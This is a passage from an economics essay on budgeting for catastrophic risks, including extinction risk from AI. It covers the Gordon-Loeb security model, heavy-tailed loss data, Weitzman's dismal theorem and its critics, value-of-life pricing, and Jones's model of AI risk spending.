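The 37% cap is therefore almost useless for very large losses. For a loss of $10,000 trillion, the cap allows a budget of $368 trillion, more than a hundred times the best budget under the first function. A planner who spent up to the cap would waste nearly all of that money.

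A large budget also may not buy much safety. Suppose 30% of potential failures get past every safeguard, as in the earlier example of a shared weakness. The best budget for the $10,000 trillion loss is then $2.64 trillion, but the chance of failure is still just above 3%, which leaves an expected loss of about $303 trillion.

### An infinite loss

If L is infinite, the expected loss is infinite whether the planner in the worked example spends $10 billion and leaves a 5% chance of failure or spends $90 billion and leaves a 1% chance. The net benefit, [v − S(z, v)]L − z, is also infinite for every positive budget, so neither quantity can be used to rank them. The condition for the best budget has no solution, because it requires −S_z to equal 1/L, which is now zero, and S_z never reaches zero under Gordon and Loeb's conditions.

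The best budget grows without limit as L does, but this result covers only finite losses, so it doesn't show that an infinite loss justifies spending everything. If L is infinite, the formula gives no reason to prefer $90 billion to $10 billion. A planner may still sensibly prefer a 1% chance of disaster to a 5% chance, but that preference comes from comparing probabilities and doesn't determine when to stop spending.

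The exception is when some finite sum, b, buys complete safety. A failure that cannot happen adds nothing to the expected loss, so the total cost of spending b is just b, while every smaller budget leaves an infinite expected loss. The formula then gives a budget of exactly b, whether that is $100 billion or half of the world's output. Willemson argues that some real threats can be eliminated for a finite sum. Gordon and Loeb assume that none can, although they give an example of perfect security, a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where the information is safe because nobody can use it.

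Not building an AI system provides a similar kind of safety. It gives up the value of whatever the system would have done, which may be very large but is presumably finite. But the exception requires the remaining chance of failure to be exactly zero. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone else builds the system and causes the same disaster, the expected loss is infinite again. If a planner also counts nuclear war or a major asteroid impact as an infinite loss, the total expected loss stays infinite even after the risk from AI is removed.

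### A random loss with no finite average

So far each failure has had a single cost. In practice, the cost of a failure varies, and a risk-neutral planner would use its average as L. Suppose the loss follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a, and the planner again caps it, this time at M times the minimum. The chance of a loss above x times the minimum is x^(−a), and the average, in units of the minimum, is 1 plus the integral of that chance from 1 to M. This gives

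- 3 − 2/√M when a = 1.5,
- 1 + ln M when a = 1,
- 2√M − 1 when a = 0.5.

The next table assumes a minimum loss of $1 trillion and the value of S from the worked example. Each cell gives the average loss, followed by the best budget.

| Cap on the loss | Index 1.5 | Index 1 | Index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | $2.8 trillion; $43 billion | $5.6 trillion; $65 billion | $19 trillion; $128 billion |
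| $10,000 trillion | $2.98 trillion; $45 billion | $10.2 trillion; $91 billion | $199 trillion; $436 billion |
| $1 million trillion | $3.0 trillion; $45 billion | $14.8 trillion; $112 billion | $1,999 trillion; $1.4 trillion |

With an index of 1.5, the cap hardly matters because the average approaches $3 trillion, and the planner can budget for that without deciding how bad the worst case could be. With an index of 1 or 0.5, the choice of cap determines the budget. How much the budget changes with the cap again depends on S. With the exponential function and an index of 0.5, the three budgets would be about $52 billion, $76 billion and $99 billion.

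Averaging past losses doesn't solve the problem. The average is always finite because every past loss was finite, but Chen and Wang explain that it grows without limit as data accumulate if the true mean is infinite. With an index of 0.5, the largest of 100 losses is typically about 20,000 times the minimum, which alone adds about 200 times the minimum to the average. The largest of 1,000 losses is typically about 2 million times the minimum and adds about 2,000 times the minimum. Ten times as much data therefore tends to produce an average ten times as high. Between record losses the average tends to drift down, so it can look reassuring for a long time.

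Even at a tail index of 1.5, the sample average converges slowly. Cutting its typical error tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times for losses with finite variance.

A heavy tail also changes which safeguards are worth the most. With an index of 0.5, a safeguard that lowers the largest possible loss from $10,000 trillion to $100 trillion cuts the average loss from $199 trillion to $19 trillion, about as much as making the failure ten times less likely. With an index of 1.5, the same safeguard cuts the average by only 6%. If losses from AI failures have very heavy tails, limiting how far a failure can spread may deserve more money than making it rarer. The Gordon–Loeb model can't show this because it assumes that spending affects only the chance of a failure.

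Chen and Wang describe several ways to compare losses that have no finite average. One is to use a percentile, such as the loss that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, which is always finite. Another, which they adapt from economics, compares two losses percentile by percentile and adds up the differences. This can rank two losses even when both averages are infinite, but it can't set a safety budget. If the index is 1 or below, even a tiny reduction in the chance of failure makes the sum of the differences infinite, which outweighs any finite cost, so the method always favors the larger budget.

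### Why pooling losses doesn't help

If the average loss is infinite, a common defense of risk neutrality fails, because an organization facing many independent risks can no longer expect to pay roughly the average in the long run. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that pooling such risks can make matters worse.

Suppose two firms face independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 and agree to split both losses equally. Alone, each firm has a 1/x chance of losing more than x times the minimum. After the agreement, that chance is

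1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²),

which is higher for every x above 1. The chance of losing more than ten times the minimum, for example, rises from 10% to about 11.5%. The penalty is larger when the tail is heavier. If 100 firms share losses with an index of 0.5, each firm's chance of an extremely large bill is about ten times what it would have been alone.

With pooling, each firm pays a smaller part of any one loss but contributes to more losses. Chen and colleagues show that for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, pooling increases each firm's chance of exceeding any given level of loss. The same is true of some other very heavy-tailed distributions, and of losses that tend not to occur together. It can't happen when the mean is finite, unless the losses are always identical, because pooling leaves a finite mean unchanged.

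Later work strengthens the result. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) shows that spreading a fixed exposure more evenly across such losses makes a large total loss more likely. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension to Pareto losses that don't all have the same distribution. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, people who hold such losses have no reason to share them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to insure them.

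Chen and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show whether a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility would prefer to pool, because the expected utility is minus infinity with or without pooling. Real losses have some upper limit, which makes their averages finite. But Chen and colleagues cite work by Ibragimov and Walden showing that, for a different family of heavy-tailed distributions, pooling still spreads outcomes more widely if the limit is high enough.

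The result would favor one large AI system over many small, independently built ones only if the damage each small system could do were proportional to its share of the work. This is doubtful, since a small system with access to the wrong network could do as much harm as a large one.

### Evidence from cyber losses

Several studies support the earlier estimates that put the tail index for cyber losses below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) draws on a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber incidents from 2008 to 2020, of which only 3,792 had a known financial loss and enough information about the company. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $24.9 million but the median was only about $0.5 million, so a few huge losses account for most of the total.

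Malavasi and colleagues estimated the tail index with the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest losses in a sample and measures how far they lie above a threshold on a logarithmic scale. Their estimates were generally below 0.5 across incident types and industries, and they concluded that cyber losses mostly follow distributions with an infinite mean. However, companies prefer not to disclose their losses, and if large losses are harder to hide than small ones, the data will make the tail look heavier than it is.

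Studies that count victims instead of dollars also find an index below 1. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimates an index of 0.7 for losses of personal data with more than 70,000 victims. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organizations. They estimate an index of 0.74 for the number of victims, but distributions with thinner tails, including the lognormal, fit their data about as well.

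The largest event in Henderson and colleagues' data was the breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. They estimate that an event a hundred times as large would cost up to $200 billion, which they call "massive but by no means crippling" for insurers. They expect such an event about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

With an index of 0.74, the average loss again depends on the cap. Suppose a MOVEit-sized event costs $2 billion, losses grow in proportion to victims, and an event at least that large occurs every 4.2 years, as they estimate. If no event can cost more than $200 billion, events at least as large as MOVEit cost about $4.7 billion a year on average. The average rises to $9.7 billion with a cap of $2 trillion and $18.7 billion with a cap of $20 trillion. A budget based on the $200 billion cap would be far too low if the correct cap were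 $20 trillion.

Heavy tails also occur outside cybersecurity. Chen and Wang cite tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed procedures. Of the eight lines of business covered by the operational estimates, six have estimates below 1, but only two are statistically significantly below it, so for most of these lines we can't tell from the data whether the average loss is finite.

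### Wars, pandemics and the size of the population

Deaths, unlike financial losses, have an obvious upper limit, the size of the population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. From the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated a tail index of about 0.67, which is about four standard errors below the range in which the average would be finite. Yet the population limit makes the true average finite, as it does for pandemics.

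Cirillo and Taleb correct for this by transforming the data. Let y be the number of deaths, m the smallest number they consider and H the world population. They replace y with

m − H ln((H − y)/(H − m)).

When y is small compared with H, the transformed value is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, the transformed value goes to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed values, which have no upper limit, and then reverse the transformation to calculate a finite average for the original values.

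They also rescale past wars to today's population, so that a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counts as 1% of humanity now. Among rescaled conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the average in the data is 17.7 million deaths and the corrected average is 36.9 million, so relying on the historical average would underestimate expected deaths by about half. The correction uses a population of 7.2 billion as the upper limit on deaths. Increasing the limit to 9 billion raises the corrected average only to 40.4 million, so the result doesn't depend on knowing the exact limit.

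Even when the limit on losses is known, the average loss depends on how the limit is applied. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, compare their smooth transformation with two cruder methods: discarding every outcome above the limit, or counting each one as equal to it. They prefer the smooth transformation because the other methods create an abrupt break at the limit. For a Pareto loss with an index of 0.5 and a distant limit H, the average is √H if the planner discards the outcomes above H and rescales the rest, about 1.8√H with the smooth transformation, and about 2√H if every outcome above H counts as H.

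The upper limit on the monetary loss from an AI failure is uncertain. Taleb and Cirillo suggest that a firm's losses can't exceed its capitalization. An AI developer could use that limit to calculate a finite budget, but the budget would leave out damage to other people, even if that damage was ten times what the firm was worth.

The evidence on pandemics is weaker than the evidence on wars. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb use 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of all the deaths in the data. For the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, correcting for population size raises the average from 13.9 million deaths to 20.1 million. Cirillo and Taleb estimate an index of about 0.62 from these same epidemics, but the estimate is only about 1.2 standard errors from the finite-mean range, and they concede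 in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, shows that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics well. Data that Corral simulated from the fitted distribution also passed the same tests that had suggested an infinite mean. In both the simulated and the real data, the estimated tail index rises with the threshold, whereas a true Pareto tail would give a stable value. A Pareto tail does about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

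This is a good objection to the claim that pandemics have an infinite mean, but it doesn't make the mean much easier to use. With Corral's fitted values, the mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, roughly five times the mean in the historical data. More than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Counting each of those as killing everyone lowers the mean to about 14 million. Even a finite mean can depend mostly on events that nobody has observed, so a planner still has to think about the worst possible case.

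### What this means for AI incidents

Chen and Wang's 2024 list of tail estimates includes no AI incidents. The closest entries are cyber losses and cost overruns in IT projects, whose tail index can be 1 or lower. Either may be a reasonable guide to ordinary AI failures, such as a data leak or a botched deployment.

Estimating the index for AI incidents directly would take a lot of data. When the true index is near 1, the standard error of a Hill estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of large losses used, so telling an index of 0.9 from an index of 1 with reasonable confidence takes about 400 large losses. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of a sample, so a researcher would need at least 8,000 incidents with known costs. The incidents would also have to come from broadly similar systems, which is hard when systems change every few months.

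Even a good estimate for ordinary incidents might not apply to catastrophes. Henderson and colleagues assume that small and large cyber events come from the same distribution, and they can partly check this because their data include four events that cost around $1 billion or more. The assumption is much harder to defend for AI, because a catastrophe might require abilities that no system in the data had. In that case, the frequency of smaller incidents would be little help in estimating a catastrophe's likelihood or cost.

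## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the replies to it

Planners can learn little about catastrophes from ordinary failures. In a 2009 analysis of climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this ignorance can be enough to make a cost-benefit calculation break down. Under the assumptions of his result, which he called the dismal theorem, one more unit of consumption in the future has an infinite expected value today.

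The infinity in Weitzman's theorem comes from how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have lost almost everything. A risk-neutral planner ignores this and counts only the money lost, which is finite on average because a society can't lose more than everything it consumes.

### How the average becomes infinite

The argument has four steps.

1. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, so that c = 0.1 means a fall of 90%. Suppose ln c follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, but nobody knows how spread out it is.
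2. The planner estimates the spread from past observations. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, explains that allowing for errors in this estimate turns the forecast into a Student-t distribution. It looks much like the normal distribution in the middle, but its tails are fat, meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size. With ten observations, an outcome ten estimated standard deviations below the average has a chance of a few in a million. If the planner knew the spread exactly, the chance would be less than one in 10²³.
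3. Marginal utility is the value of a little more consumption to someone who has c. The model sets it at c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone living on a hundredth.
4. The planner multiplies each outcome's marginal utility by its probability and adds up the results. As ln c falls, marginal utility grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power. The products eventually grow without limit, and so does their sum.

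Apart from an adjustment for time, this sum is how much present consumption society would give up for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. More observations make the tail thinner, but the sum remains infinite after any finite number of them.

Data from the middle of a distribution are weak evidence about the shape of its tail. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two forecasts of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% if the tail is Pareto and about 7 in 10 million if it is normal.

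A simpler distribution shows how the average behaves. Let c lie between 0 and 1 with density 2c, so the chance that consumption falls below c is c². Society then has a 1% chance of losing more than 90% of its consumption and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing more than 99%. The average loss is one-third. With η = 3, marginal utility is c^(−3), and its average over outcomes above a cutoff ε is

∫ 2c · c^(−3) dc = 2(1/ε − 1).

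Average marginal utility is 198 with a cutoff of 0.01 and 1,998 with a cutoff of 0.001. Outcomes between the two cutoffs have a combined probability of about one in 10,000, yet they account for 90% of the second average. Both figures leave out marginal utility below the cutoff. If the planner instead holds it constant there, the averages rise to 298 and 2,998.

### The floor on consumption

Weitzman did not think a society should pay an infinite price. In his original model, people die if consumption falls below a minimum set by a parameter, here called K. K resembles the value of a statistical life, measured in multiples of present consumption, but is meant to cover the loss of a civilization, not just one person. Formally, the theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as K does.

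With η = 2 and the utility of death set at zero, the utility of consuming c is 1 + K − 1/c. Life at today's consumption is therefore worth K. If a catastrophe that kills everyone has probability q, expected utility is (1 − q)K. Suppose society could remove that risk by giving up a share w of its consumption. The largest share worth paying satisfies

1 + K − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)K,

which gives w = qK/(1 + qK). The next table applies this to a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance.

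| K | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

A K of about 100 roughly matches ordinary estimates of the value of one life. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate K for a civilization, so the answer is unreliable even though the floor makes it finite.

Weitzman gives a rougher calculation with US figures. The usual value of a statistical life, $10 million, is about 200 years of average income. With greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million, the Pareto forecast gives about a 5% chance of warming of 10°C or more. If warming that severe meant the death of humanity, removing that chance would be worth about ten years of income per person. Under the normal forecast the chance is 0.64%, and the same calculation gives about 1.3 years. Weitzman calls the example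 seriously flawed and "extraordinarily nonrobust".

### Which tails are fat enough

The climate economist William Nordhaus was an early critic. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, argues that the theorem's conditions are limited and leave out many uncertain situations. A later draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, works out a simplified version. If the density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k and marginal utility is c^(−η), average marginal utility is finite only if

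k + 1 − η > 0.

In the small case, k is 1 and η is 3, so the left side is −1 and the average is infinite. If η were 1.5, the average would be 4. A fat tail therefore makes the average infinite only if it is fat enough relative to how quickly marginal utility rises.

Average utility is finite under a weaker condition, k + 2 − η > 0. With k = 1 and η = 2.5, average marginal utility is infinite but average utility is about −2.7. In that case, a planner could still rank policies by average utility, even though the price of a sure unit of future consumption is infinite.

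These combinations don't help a planner who accepts Weitzman's original assumptions. Nordhaus's version puts a power-law tail on the level of consumption, while Weitzman's puts one on its logarithm, which makes near-total losses far more likely. In Weitzman's setup, average marginal utility is infinite for every positive η, and average utility is minus infinity for every η above 1. The objection must therefore be to the setup itself, which Nordhaus also argues is wrong. Besides a sample of past values, scientists usually have theory and physical limits, which can rule out the most extreme values. Nordhaus estimates from ice-core records that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't cause more than about 12°C of warming.

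Weitzman had already answered that a limit on warming wouldn't put a useful limit on the harm, because nobody knows how bad warming at that limit would be. The harm could be as large as the value of civilization.

Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated tail index is 4.2 for falls of more than about 15%, and 2.4 (with a standard error of 0.75) for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value, Nordhaus concluded that η would have to be at least 4 to make average marginal utility infinite, which is higher than economists normally find.

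That threshold appears to be one too high. A tail index of 3 means that the chance of consumption below c is proportional to c³, so the density is proportional to c² and k is 2, not 3. The average is then infinite once η reaches 3, or 2.4 if the index is 2.4. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts the usual range for η at 1.5 to 4. The historical data therefore don't rule out an infinite average, but they don't establish one, because the calculation extends the pattern to losses close to 100%. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to global ones, since a ruined country can still trade with its neighbors and receive aid.

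### Putting a limit on marginal utility

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepts that the tails may be fat but rejects the assumption that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption falls to zero. He argues that zero consumption usually means death, and people don't pay unlimited amounts to avoid a small risk of death. Nordhaus makes the same point with an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard utility function, society should pay this to avoid any chance of impact, even one as small as 10^(−1,000,000).

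Any upper limit on marginal utility makes its average finite. Pindyck also shows that a thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the exponential makes moderate warming more likely. The table uses his formulas with η = 2 and assumes that marginal utility rises as consumption falls to a certain level, then stays constant below it.

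| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Average marginal utility, thin tail | Average marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of today's | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

The first two rows support Pindyck. If marginal utility stops rising before consumption has fallen by about 90%, preventing warming is worth more under the thin-tailed forecast. The last two rows support Weitzman, because lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% hardly affects the thin-tailed average but multiplies the fat-tailed average by almost five.

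Weitzman's 2011 reply centers on this sensitivity. He calls the infinity "a side show" and says the real problem is a lack of robustness. Economists can remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution, but the result may then depend on obscure details of how they did it. He also repeats from his 2009 reply that the fat tail he means is in the total loss of welfare, not in temperature alone. That loss combines the chance of warming, the damage it does and people's aversion to risk. Under that definition, Pindyck's fat-tailed temperatures need not produce a fat tail in welfare loss.

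Weitzman adds that a policymaker who thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models equally likely should lean toward the fat-tailed one, because wrongly assuming thin tails has worse consequences than wrongly assuming fat ones. He compares this to buying fire insurance when two equally credible advisers disagree about whether it is necessary. The table supports this only in part. If marginal utility stops rising at 1% of today's consumption, averaging the two models gives about 38, nearly three times the thin-tailed figure. If it stops at 20%, the average is 8.0, below the thin-tailed figure. A policymaker therefore can't decide which way to lean without judging how bad the worst outcomes are.

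Weitzman also has a good answer to the complaint about the utility function. In his 2009 reply, he points out that Nordhaus uses the same function in his own climate models. If the function gives absurd results at extreme temperatures, those models may also be unreliable there.

### An infinite price and a finite budget

Even if the theorem holds, its infinite price applies only to the first tiny unit of a guaranteed transfer to the future. Horowitz and Lange (2014) show in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that where this pricing applies, the best amount to spend on protection is finite.

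The small case shows why. Suppose people today consume 1 and can set aside an amount t that is certain to reach the future. Future consumption is then c + t, which can't fall below t, and average marginal utility becomes

1/(t(1 + t)²).

This value is infinite when t, the share of consumption set aside, is zero, but it falls to 98 when t is 0.01 and 8.3 when t is 0.1. As t rises, each further sacrifice hurts people today more, because their marginal utility is (1 − t)^(−3). If we ignore interest and weigh present and future people equally, the two values are equal when t is about 0.26. Society should therefore set aside about 26% of its consumption, which is a large share but far from all of it.

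The result depends on the transfer arriving intact. Antony Millner, another economist who has studied the theorem, answers that its success may itself depend on how bad the climate becomes. Suppose savings shrink in proportion to everything else, so that a society left with 1% of its consumption also keeps only 1% of its savings. The future then has c(1 + t), and the expected benefit of setting aside a little more is

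(1 + t)^(−3) ∫ (2/c) dc,

which is infinite for every t. Under that assumption, Horowitz and Lange's answer no longer applies.

AI safety spending differs from both kinds of transfer because it mainly makes a disaster less likely. Suppose a disaster would reduce consumption as in the small case, with η = 3. Average utility is then minus infinity however small the chance of disaster, so the planner can't use it to set a budget, just as with an infinite L. Horowitz and Lange's theorem doesn't give a budget either, because it concerns what society should set aside for a bad future.

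Nordhaus points out that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include a policy, so an analyst still has to work out what effect spending has. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, those impacts shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however bad they are. To show this, the analyst has to compare the policies outcome by outcome before averaging. Otherwise the calculation subtracts one infinity from another, the same problem that arises if Tan's loss D is infinite.

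A planner also has more than one disaster to prevent. Pindyck imagines twelve potential catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of output if it were the only threat. Society can't spend 120% of its output, so it has to spend less on at least some of them. How much it should spend on AI safety therefore depends partly on what it must spend on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

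### Valuing a catastrophe for a whole society

Pindyck's limit applies to marginal utility, but an analyst must still choose how to combine many people's welfare. Millner shows that some methods from social choice theory, which studies how to do this, make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even though each person's utility is bounded. For example, suppose each person's utility lies between 0 and 1 and society ranks outcomes by the logarithm of average utility. If everyone's utility is zero, the outcome's value to society is minus infinity, although no one loses more than 1.

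Millner regards this result as counterintuitive, not as a reason to accept infinite losses. He also argues that the usual welfare functions in climate economics deal poorly with disasters that change the size of the population. His alternative draws on population ethics and gives catastrophes less weight in the total. Choosing it is an ethical decision, so more data about disasters wouldn't show whether it was correct. The issue is especially important for extinction, which would reduce the population to zero.

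### What carries over to AI

Jones's recent work on AI treats death as one outcome with a finite price, so it avoids the sequence of ever-worse losses behind the dismal theorem. Weitzman and Nordhaus mention AI only in passing, and neither applies the theorem to it. Weitzman lists "runaway rogue computers" among the threats that may deserve their own rough estimates, and Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among exotic tail events.

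Extinction doesn't fit the theorem well. The theorem's infinity requires a continuous range of outcomes in which people survive on a tenth of their consumption, then a hundredth, then a thousandth, and so on. Extinction is a single outcome. If it has probability v and a finite loss of utility W, it adds a finite amount, vW, to the expected loss. That amount becomes infinite only if the planner chooses an infinite W.

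In Weitzman's model, doubt about the spread of outcomes makes extreme outcomes more likely, whereas for a single event with a fixed loss, the expected loss depends only on the average probability. If the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the expected loss is the same as if the chance were known to be 10%. The planner may have little basis for those figures, but doubt about them doesn't by itself make the expected loss infinite.

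The theorem's price has no clear meaning for extinction either. It measures the value of an extra unit of consumption in a terrible future, and after extinction nobody is left to consume it. Stored food, for example, might be priceless to the survivors of a collapse, but it would be worthless if nobody survived.

A collapse that leaves survivors is much closer to Weitzman's model. An AI failure that disabled power grids and supply chains could reduce consumption by half, by 90% or by more, and nobody has data on how likely each of those losses is. But survivors' consumption must stay well above zero, because people need a minimum amount of food and shelter to live. Once consumption falls to that minimum, a worse disaster causes more deaths instead of lowering survivors' consumption further, so the calculation again depends on the value placed on lives.

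The version of the model with a floor does apply to extinction, since it treats everything below the floor as one outcome with a chosen value. Its weakness also applies, because an analyst could justify spending anywhere from a third of the world's consumption to nearly all of it to remove a 0.5% risk, just by changing K from 100 to 10,000.

Weitzman recommends that economists keep using cost-benefit analysis but show results for many assumptions about extremes, admit how much the results vary, and put more research into the worst cases. He also warns that a proposed solution can have a fat tail of its own, giving the example of buried carbon dioxide that might escape. For AI, an equivalent would be a powerful monitoring system that could cause a disaster if it failed.

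Nordhaus and other critics also argued that governments could wait, learn how serious warming is and then change course. Weitzman replied that about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and about 20% after a thousand years, so governments might learn too late. His case for early action rests partly on how slowly the climate recovers. Applying this argument to AI would require separate evidence about how quickly people could notice a failure and whether they could still stop it.

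## Putting a finite price on human extinction

Weitzman left open the value of a lost civilization. Most economists who budget for extinction start with a less arbitrary figure, the price that governments already use for one death, and multiply it by the number of people who would die.

### What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life is an exchange rate between money and small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying. On average, the added risk will kill one of them, and together they have accepted $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. Economists typically estimate the figure from pay premiums like these, and sometimes from surveys, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking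 the Value of Life*.

A person can put a modest price on a small risk and still refuse any sum for certain death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models this with a utility function. If c is yearly consumption, measured so that today's US average is 1, and death has a utility of zero, then a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c. This is 6 at today's average and stays below 7 however rich the person becomes. At today's average consumption, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

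Now give this person a one-off risk p of dying at once, and let all payments take the form of a permanent change in consumption. The largest share w they would give up to remove the risk satisfies

7 − 1/(1 − w) = 6(1 − p),

so w = 6p/(1 + 6p). The smallest raise a that would persuade them to accept the risk satisfies

(1 − p)(7 − 1/(1 + a)) = 6.

The table compares both with the price at a constant value of life, which is simply 6p.

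| Risk of death | Price at a constant value of life | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% of consumption | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 54.5% | No sum is enough |
| 100% | 600% | 85.7% | No sum is enough |

The three figures are nearly equal for small risks, which is why a single value of life works well for road safety or air pollution. For large risks they differ widely, because a person can pay no more than they have, while the compensation they demand becomes infinite once the risk passes one in seven. It becomes infinite because even unlimited wealth would raise their utility only from 6 to 7, and a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth exactly 6.

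### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome thought this way of pricing deaths was a mistake. In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) starts from a common justification for cost-benefit analysis. If the people who gain from a project can and do pay the losers enough to make up for their losses, nobody ends up worse off. But no payment makes up for a death, because money is of no use to the dead. By this test, any project that kills someone has an infinite cost.

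The economist E. J. Mishan had avoided that result by pricing the risk beforehand, when nobody knows who will die and everyone will accept a finite sum. Broome objects that the finite price comes only from ignorance. In one of his examples, a computer has put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box. The project passes while the box is closed, but if someone opened it, the victims would refuse every offer and the project would fail. In another example, Mishan's method favors a project that will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify over one that will kill a single known person.

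Mishan's defense, as Broome quotes it, is that economists accept each person's judgment of their own interest, made "in awareness of his relative ignorance". Broome answers that the government is less ignorant, because it knows that somebody will die and that this person, whoever it is, would refuse any sum. Jones-Lee (1979) replied in *Trying to value a life*, subtitled "Why Broome does not sweep clean".

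There is a reasonable case for pricing risks in advance. Nearly every large road or power line eventually kills somebody, and people who expect to benefit from many such projects may agree to accept small risks before they know who will die. A government that already knows who will die and hides it breaks that agreement. Requiring disclosure would therefore deal with the worst of Broome's examples, but it wouldn't help with the thousand unidentified victims.

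Broome's objection changes when the risk is extinction. In his examples, the government knows that someone will die but not who. With extinction, we know that everyone would die but not whether it will happen. If the risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies, so a government that prices the risk in advance isn't exploiting people's ignorance of who the victims will be. Pricing the loss afterward wouldn't help set a budget, because the compensation due after extinction would be infinite, making the expected compensation infinite at any risk above zero.

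Broome concludes that money is a poor measure of large losses, not that life is infinitely valuable. He compares money to roses: perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but that doesn't make a fine day infinitely valuable. In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, he explains that compensation grows faster than the risk because money is worth less to someone who probably won't live to spend it.

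Broome's 1978 article leaves open one way to get a finite price: measure the loss in units of utility and assign a utility to being dead. He doubted that anyone could do this in practice. Economists now do it routinely by setting the utility of being dead at zero and choosing the utility of life to match the prices people put on small risks of death.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones takes this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. A representative person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximize

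u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where V is the utility of the rest of their life and β discounts it to the present. Extinction has a utility of zero, so it drops out of the formula. The best budget satisfies

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)βV.

This is Gordon and Loeb's condition with L replaced by βV/u′(y − x), the monetary value of a life. That value is finite and falls as spending rises, because a person with less left to consume values each remaining dollar more.

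For the failure probability, Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective spending is. The function is exponential with a floor, so it is log-convex and Lelarge's 37% cap should apply. Jones sets α through a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

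| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |

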